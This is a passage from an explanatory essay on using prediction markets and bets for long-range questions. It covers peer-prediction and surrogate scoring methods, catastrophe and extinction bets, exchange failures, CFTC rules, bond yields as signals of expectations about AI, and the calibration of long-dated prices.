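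0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8%.

If she expects the others to reason this way too, she should report 9.2%, and so on. 40% is the only figure that everyone can report without wanting to change it. But each step of reasoning closes only a tenth of the remaining gap to 40%, so traders who expect the others to think five steps ahead would still report less than 20%.

McCluskey thinks the design would be pointless if traders didn't expect anyone to become better informed. He suggests it would suit a question asked in spring 2020 about whether social media sites should suppress claims that COVID-19 came from a laboratory leak, because later traders would have better evidence.

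### Predicting other forecasters

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that doesn't use a market. It divides skilled forecasters into separate teams and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, gives the reasoning: if the teams expect each other to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them to choose.

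Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other may not settle on the most careful estimate. Karger and colleagues give the example of three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if they all give the same answer. A lazy guess is zero, a quick internet search suggests 100 million, and careful modelling suggests 500 million. They could agree on any of the three, and nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the careful modelling, they have to do it too to win the prize.

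Private knowledge is harder to reward. A forecaster who finds an important article in a language few people read has an incentive to ignore it if she thinks the other team hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. Large teams help less with a discovery that only one laboratory in the world could have made.

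In a test of the method, 1,284 people recruited online made ten forecasts in early June 2021 about conditions at the end of the month, including Covid-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. One group competed for $100 prizes for accuracy. A second competed for the same prizes by trying to match the forecasts of 17 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in an earlier tournament. A third group knew that its prizes would go to people drawn at random.

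| What the prizes rewarded | Median error (lower is better) | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the real outcome | −0.53 | 41 minutes |
| Matching the superforecasters | −0.52 | 44 minutes |
| Nothing | −0.34 | 37 minutes |

Zero on the scale is the third group's average error. The first two groups both did significantly better than the third, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance. On another measure, which also scored how well people judged their own uncertainty, the superforecaster group did slightly but significantly worse than the group rewarded for real outcomes.

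This result is good evidence for paying people to match a trusted panel, but weaker evidence for having two teams predict each other. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that the volunteers were trying to match superforecasters, who were much better at forecasting than they were. The superforecasters were also competing for prizes based on the real outcome, an incentive that a panel forecasting 2050 can't have without waiting for the outcome.

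In August 2020, Karger and colleagues had two teams predict each other's forecasts. Each team had about a dozen experienced forecasters, who estimated how many Americans would die of Covid-19 under each of 13 policies. Ordinary conditional bets wouldn't have worked well, because a government is more likely to require masks when deaths are high. Traders might therefore expect more deaths if it did, even if they believed that masks save lives. The forecasters instead had to imagine that the policy took effect at once, with everything else unchanged. Nobody can observe what would happen in that imagined case, so no market could have paid them for being right about it.

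The two teams ranked the policies in similar orders, with a correlation of 0.83, but the forecasts of deaths were too low. The median forecast without any new policy was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. The real figures were just under 379,000 in 2020 and almost 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021. Forecasters who are scored on their agreement with one another can therefore get top scores even when they share a mistake.

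In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and estimated that their reports differed from their beliefs by 15% on average. The forecasters were working on an unfamiliar emergency, with no strong official estimate of what each policy would do. People might misreport their beliefs more if they knew which answer the other team would consider respectable.

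### Scoring against an imperfect answer

Another approach is to score people against a substitute answer that is sometimes wrong, then correct for how often it is wrong. Liu, Wang and Chen developed this method in *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018), and *Replication Markets* (2020) describes its use in forecasting whether scientific findings will hold up when other researchers repeat the studies.

Suppose the substitute is wrong 20% of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no. A common penalty for a forecast is the squared distance from the truth, so someone who says 70% should lose 0.09 if the answer is yes and 0.49 if it is no. The corrected penalty when the substitute says yes is

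(0.8 × 0.09 − 0.2 × 0.49)/0.6 = −0.043.

The negative number means that she receives a small reward. When the substitute says no, swapping the 0.09 and the 0.49 gives a penalty of 0.623. If the true answer is yes, the substitute says yes 80% of the time, so her average penalty is

0.8 × (−0.043) + 0.2 × 0.623 = 0.09.

This is exactly what she would have lost if the operator had known the truth. If the true answer is no, the average comes to 0.49 in the same way. So she has the same reason to be honest as she would if someone were going to check the answer.

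Operators have difficulty finding a substitute answer whose error rate they know. *Replication Markets* uses all the participants' forecasts on many questions to estimate both the substitute answers and how often they are wrong. Under certain assumptions, a participant's average score then approaches the one they would have received using the real answers. A simpler related method, proxy scoring, treats the crowd's forecast as the truth. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes a version that first moves the crowd's average closer to 0% or 100%, because crowds tend to be too cautious.

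If the operator gets the error rate wrong, participants again have an incentive to lie. For example, if the substitute is wrong 40% of the time but the operator believes it is wrong 20% of the time, someone who believes the probability is 70% does best by reporting 57%. The operator also needs a batch of similar questions to estimate the rate. Hundreds of psychology experiments might provide one, but the origin of Covid-19 is a one-off question. And if most participants share the same prejudice on every question, the operator can't detect it from their forecasts alone.

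These scores may be more useful for finding good forecasters than for settling a distant question. *The forecasting proficiency test* notes that the original superforecasting project needed about nine months to find its best people, since it takes around 100 questions to tell skill from luck. Proxy scores can identify promising forecasters sooner, and an organiser could then put them on a panel for questions that will take decades to settle.

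### What people do when others decide their pay

Repeated play can teach people to cheat. Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment in which the computer scientist Alice Gao and colleagues paid online workers according to how their reports compared with those of other workers. The workers quickly learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more, while a group on fixed pay was more truthful. The experiment made cheating unusually easy, because it showed workers what each combination of reports would pay and let them play many rounds. Honest reporting also took no effort, which favoured fixed pay. But traders in a real market would have much more money at stake and plenty of time to study the payment formula.

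Other results are more encouraging. In *Peer prediction markets to elicit unverifiable information*, Peker had people buy or sell an asset whose value depended on how many participants answered yes to a question. This motivated them to seek out costly information in one experiment and made them more willing to admit to embarrassing behaviour in another. The second result is less relevant to forecasting, because people already know what they have done. According to Lehmann, Atanasov and colleagues found in 2025 that proxy scoring improved forecasts of unlikely events about as much as scoring against real outcomes did.

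Direct evidence on long-range questions is poor. Lehmann is especially critical of a 2020 study by Mandal and colleagues that set out to test these methods for long-term forecasting. On average, its participants did worse than random guessing. The researchers also compared the participants' reports with forecasts from an earlier tournament, whose members had competed on real accuracy, so the participants weren't really predicting one another.

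In a review revised in 2025, Lehmann covers more than 25 such methods and concludes that the evidence is too weak to recommend them yet. Srinivasan and colleagues, in a paper revised the same year, say the most important next step is to test their market experimentally.

Complexity is part of the problem. A payment formula can't motivate people who don't understand it, so many experimenters simply tell participants that honesty will earn them the most. Lehmann finds that this works well. In one experiment, people who expected no consequences said they would donate 77% of their earnings, while people whose answers were binding gave 44%. A third group, who were told that honest answers would pay best, said 47%. But such results may show only that people believed the experimenter. Traders with money at stake would eventually check whether the claim was true, and under these formulas it is true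 only if enough other traders are honest.

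## When a correct view cannot be turned into profit

A trader corrects a price because she expects to make money from it. Operators can change when they pay her and what they pay her for, but every design so far assumes that she will receive the money and that it will be useful to her then. On some questions at least one of these assumptions is false, so a trader who is right has little reason to move the price towards her estimate.

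### Money after a catastrophe

Hanson doubted that many people would bet on a nuclear war, and a short calculation shows how far their reluctance could lower the price. Let q be the chance of the event, and v the value of a dollar if it happens, compared with a dollar if it doesn't. Leaving aside the cost of waiting, p dollars in cash are worth pv to a trader if the event happens and p if it doesn't. On average that is

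p(qv + 1 − q).

If she spends them on a YES contract instead, she gets a dollar only if the event happens, so the contract is worth qv to her. The two are equal when

p = qv / (qv + 1 − q).

Suppose she puts the chance of nuclear war at 30% and thinks a dollar would be a fifth as useful afterwards. By the formula, the most she would pay for YES is 0.06/0.76, or about 8 cents. If YES costs 10 cents, she will buy NO, even though she thinks war is three times as likely as that price implies. A dollar would be worth nothing after human extinction, so she won't pay anything for YES on extinction, however likely she thinks it is.

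| Value of a dollar if the event happens | Price if everyone puts the chance at 30% | Price if everyone puts the chance at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 30 cents | 90 cents |
| 50 cents | 18 cents | 82 cents |
| 20 cents | 8 cents | 64 cents |
| 5 cents | 2 cents | 31 cents |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

An observer who knew v, the value of a dollar after a nuclear war relative to its value without one, could calculate the implied chance of war from the price. A price of 2 cents means a 2% chance if dollars keep their value, 9% if v is 0.2, and 29% if v is 0.05. But nobody knows how useful money would be after a nuclear war, and traders probably disagree about it.

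Lesser disasters can distort the price the other way. In a severe depression people still need money, and an extra dollar matters more to them than usual, so a YES contract also serves as insurance. If the dollar matters three times as much, a trader who puts the chance of a depression at 30% will pay up to 56 cents for YES.

Great wealth would also make winnings less useful. In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that American output per person would grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and one other person staked $240,000 against them, according to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). If a dollar were worth the same whether they won or lost, MacAskill's side would need to think such growth more than 20% likely to expect a gain. If a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, a single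 year of 15% growth cuts its value to about 87 cents, and the threshold rises only to 22%. But if AI had made everyone ten times richer by the time they collected, the threshold would be 71%. The fairly low bar of 15% and the early deadline make this bet more informative than one on unlimited abundance.

In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, the economist Bryan Caplan describes a bet in which both distortions could appear. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wins $5,000 if AI drastically changes the world economy by the end of 2044, for better or worse. He might hardly notice the money if the change is for the better and badly need it if the change is for the worse. He also has to convince Caplan, who judges whether the conditions have plausibly been met.

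### When nobody pays

Intrade, the exchange whose records Page and Clemen studied, shut without warning in March 2013. According to a notice reproduced in *A Prediction Market Mystery* (Sethi, 2013), it closed all open contracts at their market value on 10 March and stopped paying customers. Intrade had promised to freeze enough money to cover every possible loss and to keep it in bank accounts separate from its own, but Sethi's best guess was that it hadn't kept the money separate.

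A month later the company admitted that it was $700,000 short. It asked customers with more than $1,000 in their accounts for "forbearance" so that it could stay solvent, according to CNNMoney's *Intrade faces liquidation* (2013). It hoped to recover more than $3.5 million through two legal claims but couldn't promise to repay everyone.

The closure would have hurt some holders of long-dated contracts even if all the money had been there. Someone who had bought an unpopular contract at 20 cents, and was waiting for events to prove her right, had it settled without warning at the last market price on 10 March.

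An exchange with a 3% chance of failing in any year has only a 48% chance of lasting from now until 2050. If its failure would wipe out the stakes, even someone certain of the answer should pay no more than 48 cents for a contract that pays $1 in 2050, before counting any interest she gives up. The risk is the same for YES and NO, so it lowers the value of both contracts, as a higher interest rate would.

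In a private bet, the loser may not pay, and it can be hard to find anyone to take the other side. In 2005 the climate scientist James Annan offered to bet $10,000 that 2012–2017 would be warmer than 1998–2003. Seven prominent doubters of mainstream climate science refused (Waldman, 2018, *Scientists bet $10K on the climate. Guess who lost*). One of them, the physicist Richard Lindzen, would accept only at odds of 50 to 1, winning $10,000 if temperatures fell and losing $200 if they rose. Those terms would suit anyone who thought cooling had more than a 2% chance, a very low level of confidence for a public critic of the warming forecasts.

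Two Russian solar physicists, Galina Mashnich and Vladimir Bashkirtsev, took the bet at even odds and lost. Annan said in October 2018 that they wouldn't pay. Bashkirtsev proposed a new bet for $100,000 over another eight years, but Annan declined because he didn't expect to be paid for that one either. By February 2021 the two still hadn't paid or answered Annan's emails, according to the RealClimate blog post *Don't climate bet against the house* (Gavin, 2021).

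Annan wrote that he had seen non-payment as the biggest uncertainty from the start. With d as the chance that a loser pays, an even-odds bet is worth making only if the chance of winning is above

1/(1 + d).

If d, the chance that his opponents would pay if they lost, is 50%, Annan had to be at least 67% sure of warming for the bet to be worthwhile. If d is 10%, he had to be at least 91% sure. Annan was confident enough that this didn't matter much, but somebody with a 60% estimate would have had to stay out. His opponents' acceptance is also weaker evidence of what they believed, since people who don't intend to pay have nothing to lose. Gavin makes this point and lists other climate bets that the losers didn't pay, including several for steak dinners.

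The usual remedy is to have someone else hold the stakes, as Frank did for John and Mary. One reader of the post bet $1,000 in December 2020 on who would become American president the next month. A neutral third party held both sides' cheques, and the reader got his money. Another reader made a twenty-year bet, in four stages, on warming. Each side had won one stage when the reader's opponent died, and the other two stages were cancelled.

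### When the law or an employer forbids the trade

American regulators can keep a contract off the market even if many people want to trade it. On 4 December 2026 the CFTC approved a final rule, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations*, which amends its Regulation 40.11 (Newsroom America, *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities*, 2026). The rule covers contracts on terrorism, assassination, war, gaming and anything unlawful under federal or state law. The agency has 90 days to review such a contract and can block it if it finds it contrary to the public interest (EconoTimes, *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts*, 2026). A two-step test replaces blanket bans (Gayed, *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*, 2026). The rule takes effect 60 days after publication (CoinLab, *CFTC finalizes public-interest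 test for prediction markets*, 2026).

Nuclear war is on the list, but temperatures in 2050 and the origin of Covid-19 aren't. Blocking a market on a war that would ruin the value of money loses little information, because the market's price would have been unreliable anyway. More would be lost if the war were between two distant countries, since most traders could still spend their winnings.

The law may also change while a contract is running. In October 2026 the CFTC proposed rules to confirm that it, rather than the states, has exclusive authority over event contracts on sport, politics and culture, according to Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*. A buyer of a contract on 2050 has to consider whether the next several governments will take the same view.

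In November 2012 the CFTC sued Intrade for letting American customers trade illegal options. Intrade told those customers to close their positions quickly and withdraw their money by the end of the year, so anybody waiting for a distant event had to sell at the current price. In 2018 a court ordered Intrade and a sister company to pay a $3 million penalty, and the two companies also gave up almost $250,000 that went to American customers, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in District of Columbia Orders “Prediction Market” Companies to Pay* (2018).

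Other rules stop particular people from trading on what they know. Since 2010, American law has barred federal employees from using non-public information from their jobs to trade in markets that the CFTC regulates, and a 2012 law extended the ban to members of Congress. A scientist at a federal agency who sees next month's temperature figures early can't legally trade on them. The ban delays the information from reaching the market price, but it also protects other traders, who might stay away if they expected to lose to insiders. Hanson's neutrino company differs because it paid for its own discovery.

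Employers can forbid their staff to bet on anything in their own field. If universities had done so in 1915, the geologists who privately found continental drift plausible couldn't have bet that it was true.

Anonymity would help people whose colleagues disapprove of their opinions, but American exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities under reporting rules that start on 29 January 2027 (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). This should make insider trading and manipulation easier to detect, but a dissenting expert will have to trust the exchange and the regulator with her name.

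Some markets limit how much each person can stake. In the University of Iowa's markets, the limit is $500. An expert who puts the chance at 70% can spend that on a thousand contracts at 50 cents and expect to gain $200. That is a decent reward for an opinion she already holds, but it wouldn't cover a $500 study. The limit also restrains manipulators, though a determined one could recruit friends to trade for him.

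The Pentagon cancelled the Policy Analysis Market before any trading began, so it never tested any limit. Wolfers and Zitzewitz describe plans for contracts on economic health, civil stability and military activity, and possibly on specific events, such as whether American forces would leave a country within two years. Traders could have combined an economic event with a political one, which would have shown how they thought the two were connected. On 28 July 2003 two senators denounced the project as a betting parlour for atrocities, and the Pentagon cancelled it the next day.

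The obvious moral objection is that somebody could profit from an attack, or even carry one out to win a bet. A small market would offer an attacker little money, and somebody who knew of an attack in advance could probably make far more by betting against airline shares. But the officials responsible would still have taken the blame for any distasteful contract, while few people would have noticed a slightly better forecast of Egypt's economy. Sponsors of markets on politically sensitive questions face much the same trade-off today.

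### Charity and play money

Long Bets is a website where people bet real money on questions that take years to settle, but winners can't keep the money. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, launched it in 2002. Anyone can publish a prediction for $50. If somebody challenges it, each side stakes the same amount, at least $200. The bet must run for at least two years, and the total goes to the winner's chosen charity.

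Gwern, in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, looked at whether a donor could use the site to increase her giving. Suppose the site's fund grows by 3% a year, while the donor could earn 7% by investing the money herself and donating it later. With p as her chance of winning and t as the number of years, the bet is worthwhile only if

2p × 1.03ᵗ > 1.07ᵗ.

| Length of the bet | Chance of winning that she needs |
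|---|---|
| 2 years | 54% |
| 5 years | 60% |
| 10 years | 73% |
| 15 years | 89% |
| 18 years | 99% |

If a bet takes more than about 18 years to settle, even a certain win isn't enough to make it worthwhile. The assumed 3% return on the stakes is optimistic, because the foundation keeps half of the fund's growth. If the stakes earned nothing, the limit would be a little over ten years.

This calculation applies to someone who was going to give the money away anyway. A person who values a dollar in her charity's hands at 40 cents would refuse even an immediate and certain win, because she would pay a dollar to send the charity two dollars, which are worth only 80 cents to her.

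Even odds exclude many useful disagreements. Wegener couldn't have used the site to claim that continental drift had a one in five chance of being true, because at even odds he would have had to bet against his own theory. Two people who put the chance of an event at 60% and 100% can't bet with each other, because both would bet that it will happen.

Gwern found the site almost inactive. In February 2017 it had 29 registered bets, 20 of them still open. The open bets totaled about $1,042,000, all but $41,800 of it from Warren Buffett's bet on index funds. Expired predictions had proved false more than three times as often as true, although each predictor had presumably thought their own at least 50% likely. In a normal market, traders would have exploited this overconfidence. Gwern identified about 41 predictions that looked profitable to bet against, but few or none of the predictors accepted.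 They had paid only the $50 fee and didn't have to stake anything until they agreed to a bet. Gwern recommended closing the site.

It is hard to tell from this how much the charity rule is to blame, because the site also had poor returns, even odds, little publicity and several years of technical trouble.

Play money avoids most of the legal problems, and it seems to work well on questions that settle quickly. Wolfers and Zitzewitz report that a real-money exchange and a play-money exchange were about equally accurate over the 2003 American football season. They suggest that play money may have an advantage because traders can accumulate it only by predicting well, whereas a poor forecaster can bring outside wealth to a real-money exchange.

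But football results arrive within days, and many people follow the sport for fun. A question about 2050 has neither advantage, so points may not be enough to make people study it. Prizes for accuracy improved the forecasts of Karger and colleagues' volunteers. But the prices that Rasooly and Rozzi manipulated recovered only partly, whether traders used real or play money, which suggests that real money doesn't by itself make traders attentive.

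### Paying the pessimist first

Neither points nor dollars would be worth anything after extinction, so someone who expects the world to end can benefit from a bet only if she is paid beforehand. In 2012 the economist Garett Jones suggested a bet that works this way. As *Betting on bad futures* explains it, Bob, who expects the world to survive, pays Alice now, and if the world still exists on the agreed date, she pays him back a larger amount.

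Caplan made such a bet in 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who fears that AI will destroy humanity. Caplan paid $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface on that date. Either man's heirs can inherit his side of the bet, according to Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*.

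Let q be the chance that the world ends in this way. If Yudkowsky values a dollar in 2030 as much as a dollar in 2017, he gains $100 and expects to repay 200(1 − q), so he breaks even when

100 = 200(1 − q),

or q = 50%. That is equivalent to a risk of about 5% a year for 13 years. If he prefers to have money sooner, and values each year's delay at 2%, the $200 is worth only $155 to him in 2017 and he breaks even at 35%.

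Yudkowsky's acceptance of the bet doesn't show that he put the chance of extinction above 35% or 50%, because that inference ignores the alternatives to betting. Caplan describes the bet as mainly one on interest rates. It doubles his $100 by 2030 if the world survives, the same return as an investment earning 5.5% a year above inflation. Both would be worthless if the world ended, so the chance of extinction doesn't affect which is better for him. The bet is better as long as he can't earn 5.5% elsewhere.

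The same is true for Yudkowsky. If he could borrow $100 at 3% above inflation, he would owe about $147 in 2030 instead of $200, and he wouldn't have to repay that after an apocalypse either. A pessimist who could get such a loan should prefer it to the bet, however likely he thinks an apocalypse is. Yudkowsky may have had another motive. According to the bet's terms, he doesn't want the world to end and was trying to exploit Caplan's perfect record of winning bets.

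In Caplan's *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), Greg Colburn accepts similar terms over a shorter period. He received $250 and will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, on 1 January 2030. If he values money equally at both dates, he still breaks even at a 50% chance of the world ending before then, but the implied interest rate is now at least 19% a year. That is roughly a credit card rate, so he probably wanted to make a public statement more than he wanted the cash.

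Caplan says he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the final years. This is a fair challenge to anyone who is nearly certain of extinction by a known date, but it is much weaker against someone who puts the chance at 30%, since by her own estimate she would have a 70% chance of facing ruinous debts. She may also care less about luxuries than about preventing the disaster, and she can't borrow much without collateral.

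The lack of collateral also keeps pay-first bets small. The optimist is lending to someone who sees little point in saving to repay the loan. If the pessimist deposited $200 as security, he would have $100 less to spend before 2030 than if he had never bet. So the bet depends on the pessimist's reputation, and an exchange open to strangers would have difficulty offering it on a large scale.

### Reading beliefs from interest rates

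Governments and companies already borrow very large sums from savers who expect to be alive to collect repayment. If savers came to doubt this, they would spend more now and lend only at a higher rate. They would also save less if they expected to be rich, because they would need the money less later. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) therefore argues that inflation-adjusted long-term interest rates should rise if investors expect AI to cause either extinction or explosive economic growth.

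The standard textbook relation behind this is the Ramsey rule, which in a simple form is

r = ρ + δ + γg.

In the formula r = ρ + δ + γg, r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If impatience is 1%, growth is 2%, γ is 1 and there is no chance of extinction, the rate is 3%. A 3% yearly chance of extinction raises it to 6%. Without that risk, growth of 30% a year, which Chow and colleagues use as their benchmark for transformative AI, raises it to 31%.

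Bonds have an advantage over prediction market contracts because their prices can reflect the chance that money becomes worthless. Andrews and Farboodi (2026) show in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that the ratio between the prices of two assets that pay on the same date depends only on the cases in which money still has value. A YES price is such a ratio, because it compares a YES contract with a complete set, so it can't reflect that chance. But people pay less for a single bond when they doubt that its payout will be any use to them.

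An investor who worries about extinction before others do can also profit while there is still time to spend the money. She can borrow for thirty years at a fixed rate or bet that bond prices will fall, and she gains as soon as other people start to share her concern.

Chow and colleagues support their theory with data on inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. When long-term rates were higher, growth over the next 10 to 20 years also tended to be higher. They acknowledge that these periods overlap, so they aren't independent observations. They also used surveys of expected inflation in 89 countries and found similar results.

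In an earlier forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. But inferring risk from interest rates is better at ruling out near-certainty than moderate risk. By the same logic, a 30% chance of extinction within thirty years should add only about 1.2 percentage points to the thirty-year rate, and a 10% chance about a third of a point. Changes in inflation policy or government borrowing can easily move rates by that much.

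Economists also disagree about the direction of the effect. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which the households that are richest when AI arrives end up controlling most of its labour. Expecting this raised one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%. In a later model by Maresca, summarised in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rose from 2% to 11%, but the rate on safe loans fell almost to zero. Maresca advises caution about using bond yields to measure what markets expect from AI.

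Andrews and Farboodi studied how bond yields moved around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields on US government bonds fell around these dates, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner. The researchers compared these dates with others chosen at random, and checked that no two or three releases accounted for the pattern.

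Investors therefore seem to treat AI progress as important, but yields moved in the opposite direction from what Chow and colleagues would expect. In a standard model with γ at 2, the average release led investors to lower either their forecast of consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or their estimate of the yearly chance of extinction or limitless abundance by 0.098 points. The second reading is hard to believe because, if the effect of each release had lasted, thirty releases would have cut that estimate by almost three points, so investors would have had to start with a very high one.

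Other explanations don't require investors to become gloomier about growth or less worried about extinction. Uncertainty about AI might make people save more, although Andrews and Farboodi found little sign of this. AI might also shift wealth to rich households that save a lot. Lustig, Kung and Paron suggest in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that it might make government debt safer, because when growth speeds up, the American government collects much more tax but spends only slightly more. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt.

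The result also depends on which releases are counted. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields rose around releases of models that anyone can download. When these were combined with the other releases, the overall effect was hard to distinguish from zero.

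## How accurate long-range prices have been

The accuracy of long-dated contracts is hard to check because an analyst needs many settled contracts to find out whether those priced at 80 cents pay out 80% of the time. If the true figure were 87%, as it was on Intrade, she would need about 120 unrelated contracts to rule out luck. To test prices ten years before settlement, she would need a similar number that had traded for at least ten years before settling, and neither Kalshi nor Polymarket is old enough to have any.

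### Which questions have settled

The long-running questions that have already settled aren't typical. Suppose an exchange opened 100 markets at the start of 2021, each on whether a different event would happen by the end of 2050. Traders correctly priced each at 30 cents, and one more of the events happens each year. By the end of 2026, six markets have settled, all as YES, and the other 94 are still open. An analyst who counted only settled markets would conclude that events priced at 30 cents always happen.

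Sorting markets by how long they lasted creates the opposite error. A market on whether a minister will resign this year ends early if she resigns and runs until December if she doesn't. Markets that last the full year are therefore mostly ones in which the event didn't happen, and their early prices look too high even if they were right. An analyst can avoid both errors by sorting markets by their original deadlines and waiting until those deadlines have passed.

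### The Brier score

Distant events are also harder to foresee by any method, and the Brier score, the usual measure of accuracy, doesn't separate this difficulty from bias. The score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, averaged over many forecasts. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

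Suppose it rains on half the days in some town. The evening before, a forecaster can say either 90% or 10%, and it rains on exactly nine in ten of her 90% days and one in ten of her 10% days. Her average score is

0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09.

A year ahead, her best forecast is 50% for every day, which scores 0.25. That score is almost three times as bad, even though her forecasts are perfectly calibrated both times. A calibrated forecast of p scores p(1 − p) on average, so scores get worse as uncertainty grows.

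A forecaster can also score well despite a bias. If he gives a 15% chance to events that happen 5% of the time, his estimate is three times too high. He still scores 0.058, which is better than the evening rain forecast, but only because the events are rare.

A skill score allows for this by comparing the forecaster with someone who knows only how often such events happen. If that frequency is r,

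skill = 1 − Brier score / (r(1 − r)).

The evening forecast has a skill score of 0.64, and the year-ahead forecast has no skill. The forecaster who always says 15% scores −0.21, so he would have done better to say 5% every time.

### Iowa prices against 964 polls

The University of Iowa's election markets provide the best-known evidence on longer horizons. Their vote-share contracts pay a fraction of a dollar equal to a candidate's share of the vote, so a price of 53 cents is a forecast of 53%. Berg, Nelson and Rietz (2008), in *Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run*, collected 964 national polls from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004. They paired each poll with the market's closing price on the poll's last day of interviews, left out undecided voters and minor candidates, and checked whether the poll or the price came closer to the result.

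| Days before the election | Number of polls | How often the market was closer |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 360 | 74% |
| 66 to 100 | 131 | 84% |
| 32 to 65 | 173 | 68% |
| 6 to 31 | 222 | 73% |
| 5 or fewer | 78 | 68% |

More than 100 days before an election, the polls missed a party's vote share by an average of 4.49 percentage points, and the market missed it by 2.65. In the last five days, the average errors were 1.62 points for the polls and 1.11 for the market. Candidates usually rise in the polls during their party's convention and then fall back, but market prices showed no such jump. At more than 100 days, the market was also closer than an average of the last five polls 70% of the time.

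Raw polls are a weak benchmark that far before an election, because they measure how people would vote today. A forecaster could do better by assuming that large early leads will shrink. Berg and colleagues used raw polls because researchers don't agree on how to adjust them, and because many other questions have no past record to base an adjustment on. The political scientists Erikson and Wlezien (2012) are more sceptical and write of the "purported success" of election markets.

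The number of polls also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. There were only five elections, and 195 of the 360 early polls came from 2004. If traders judge a race well or badly for months, that same judgment is counted again with every poll taken during that time. In 1988, for example, the polls were closer in 12 of the 13 comparisons made 32 to 65 days before the election.

Vote-share contracts also suit a market with long waits. Locking up traders' money pushes prices towards 50 cents, but this hardly affects a contract worth 53 cents. At an interest rate of 5% a year, a one-year wait moves the middle of the price range by about a seventh of a cent. The Iowa results are therefore a poor guide to prices for events with a 5% or 95% chance.

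### Prices on Kalshi and Polymarket

Newer exchanges offer far more data, though over shorter periods. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) analysed 292 million trades in 327,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. Le grouped the trades by subject and time left, and measured how far the prices in each group leaned towards 50%.

The measure uses odds. A price of 70 cents means odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33 to 1. Le estimated a slope, s, such that raising the market's odds to the power s gives the true odds. As a probability, this is

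pˢ / (pˢ + (1 − p)ˢ).

A slope of 1 means prices are right, a slope above 1 means they are too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme. With a slope of 1.73, a 70-cent contract has an 81% chance of paying out, because its odds of 2.33 to 1 become 4.33 to 1. The table gives Le's slopes for Kalshi.

| Subject | Slope, 12 to 24 hours left | Slope, over a month left | Chance implied by 70 cents, over a month left |
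|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.48 | 1.73 | 81% |
| Sport | 1.05 | 1.74 | 81% |
| Weather | 0.91 | 1.37 | 76% |
| Cryptocurrency | 1.01 | 1.36 | 76% |
| Finance | 0.98 | 1.20 | 73% |
| Entertainment | 0.89 | 0.96 | 69% |

In five of the six subjects, distant prices leaned towards 50%, as they did in Page and Clemen's study. Political prices leaned strongly towards 50% even with less than a day to go, when traders lose almost no interest on the money they have tied up, so lost interest can't be the whole explanation. Le suggests that committed partisans on both sides bet against each other and hold the price near the middle. That is plausible, but Le had no data on who the traders were. Thousands of political contracts also depend on the same few elections, so if the favourites win on one election night, a year of prices will look too cautious. The political slope was smaller on Polymarket,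 averaging 1.31.

The "over a month" group mixes contracts with five weeks left and contracts with a year or more left, so its slopes are no use for correcting the price of a contract about 2050. The correction also omits any general tendency to overprice YES, which Le estimated separately and which may matter a lot on distant questions.

Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?* (2026) examined Polymarket and Kalshi markets that might be useful to people other than the bettors, measuring accuracy 7, 30 and 90 days before settlement. Heavier trading went with better accuracy only in markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample. This fits the idea that a shortage of traders reduces accuracy most on distant questions. But in *Behind the scenes*, a follow-up interview in Asterisk, the article's author said that heavy trading had begun only perhaps 18 months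 earlier on Polymarket and six months earlier on Kalshi.

### Longer questions without real money

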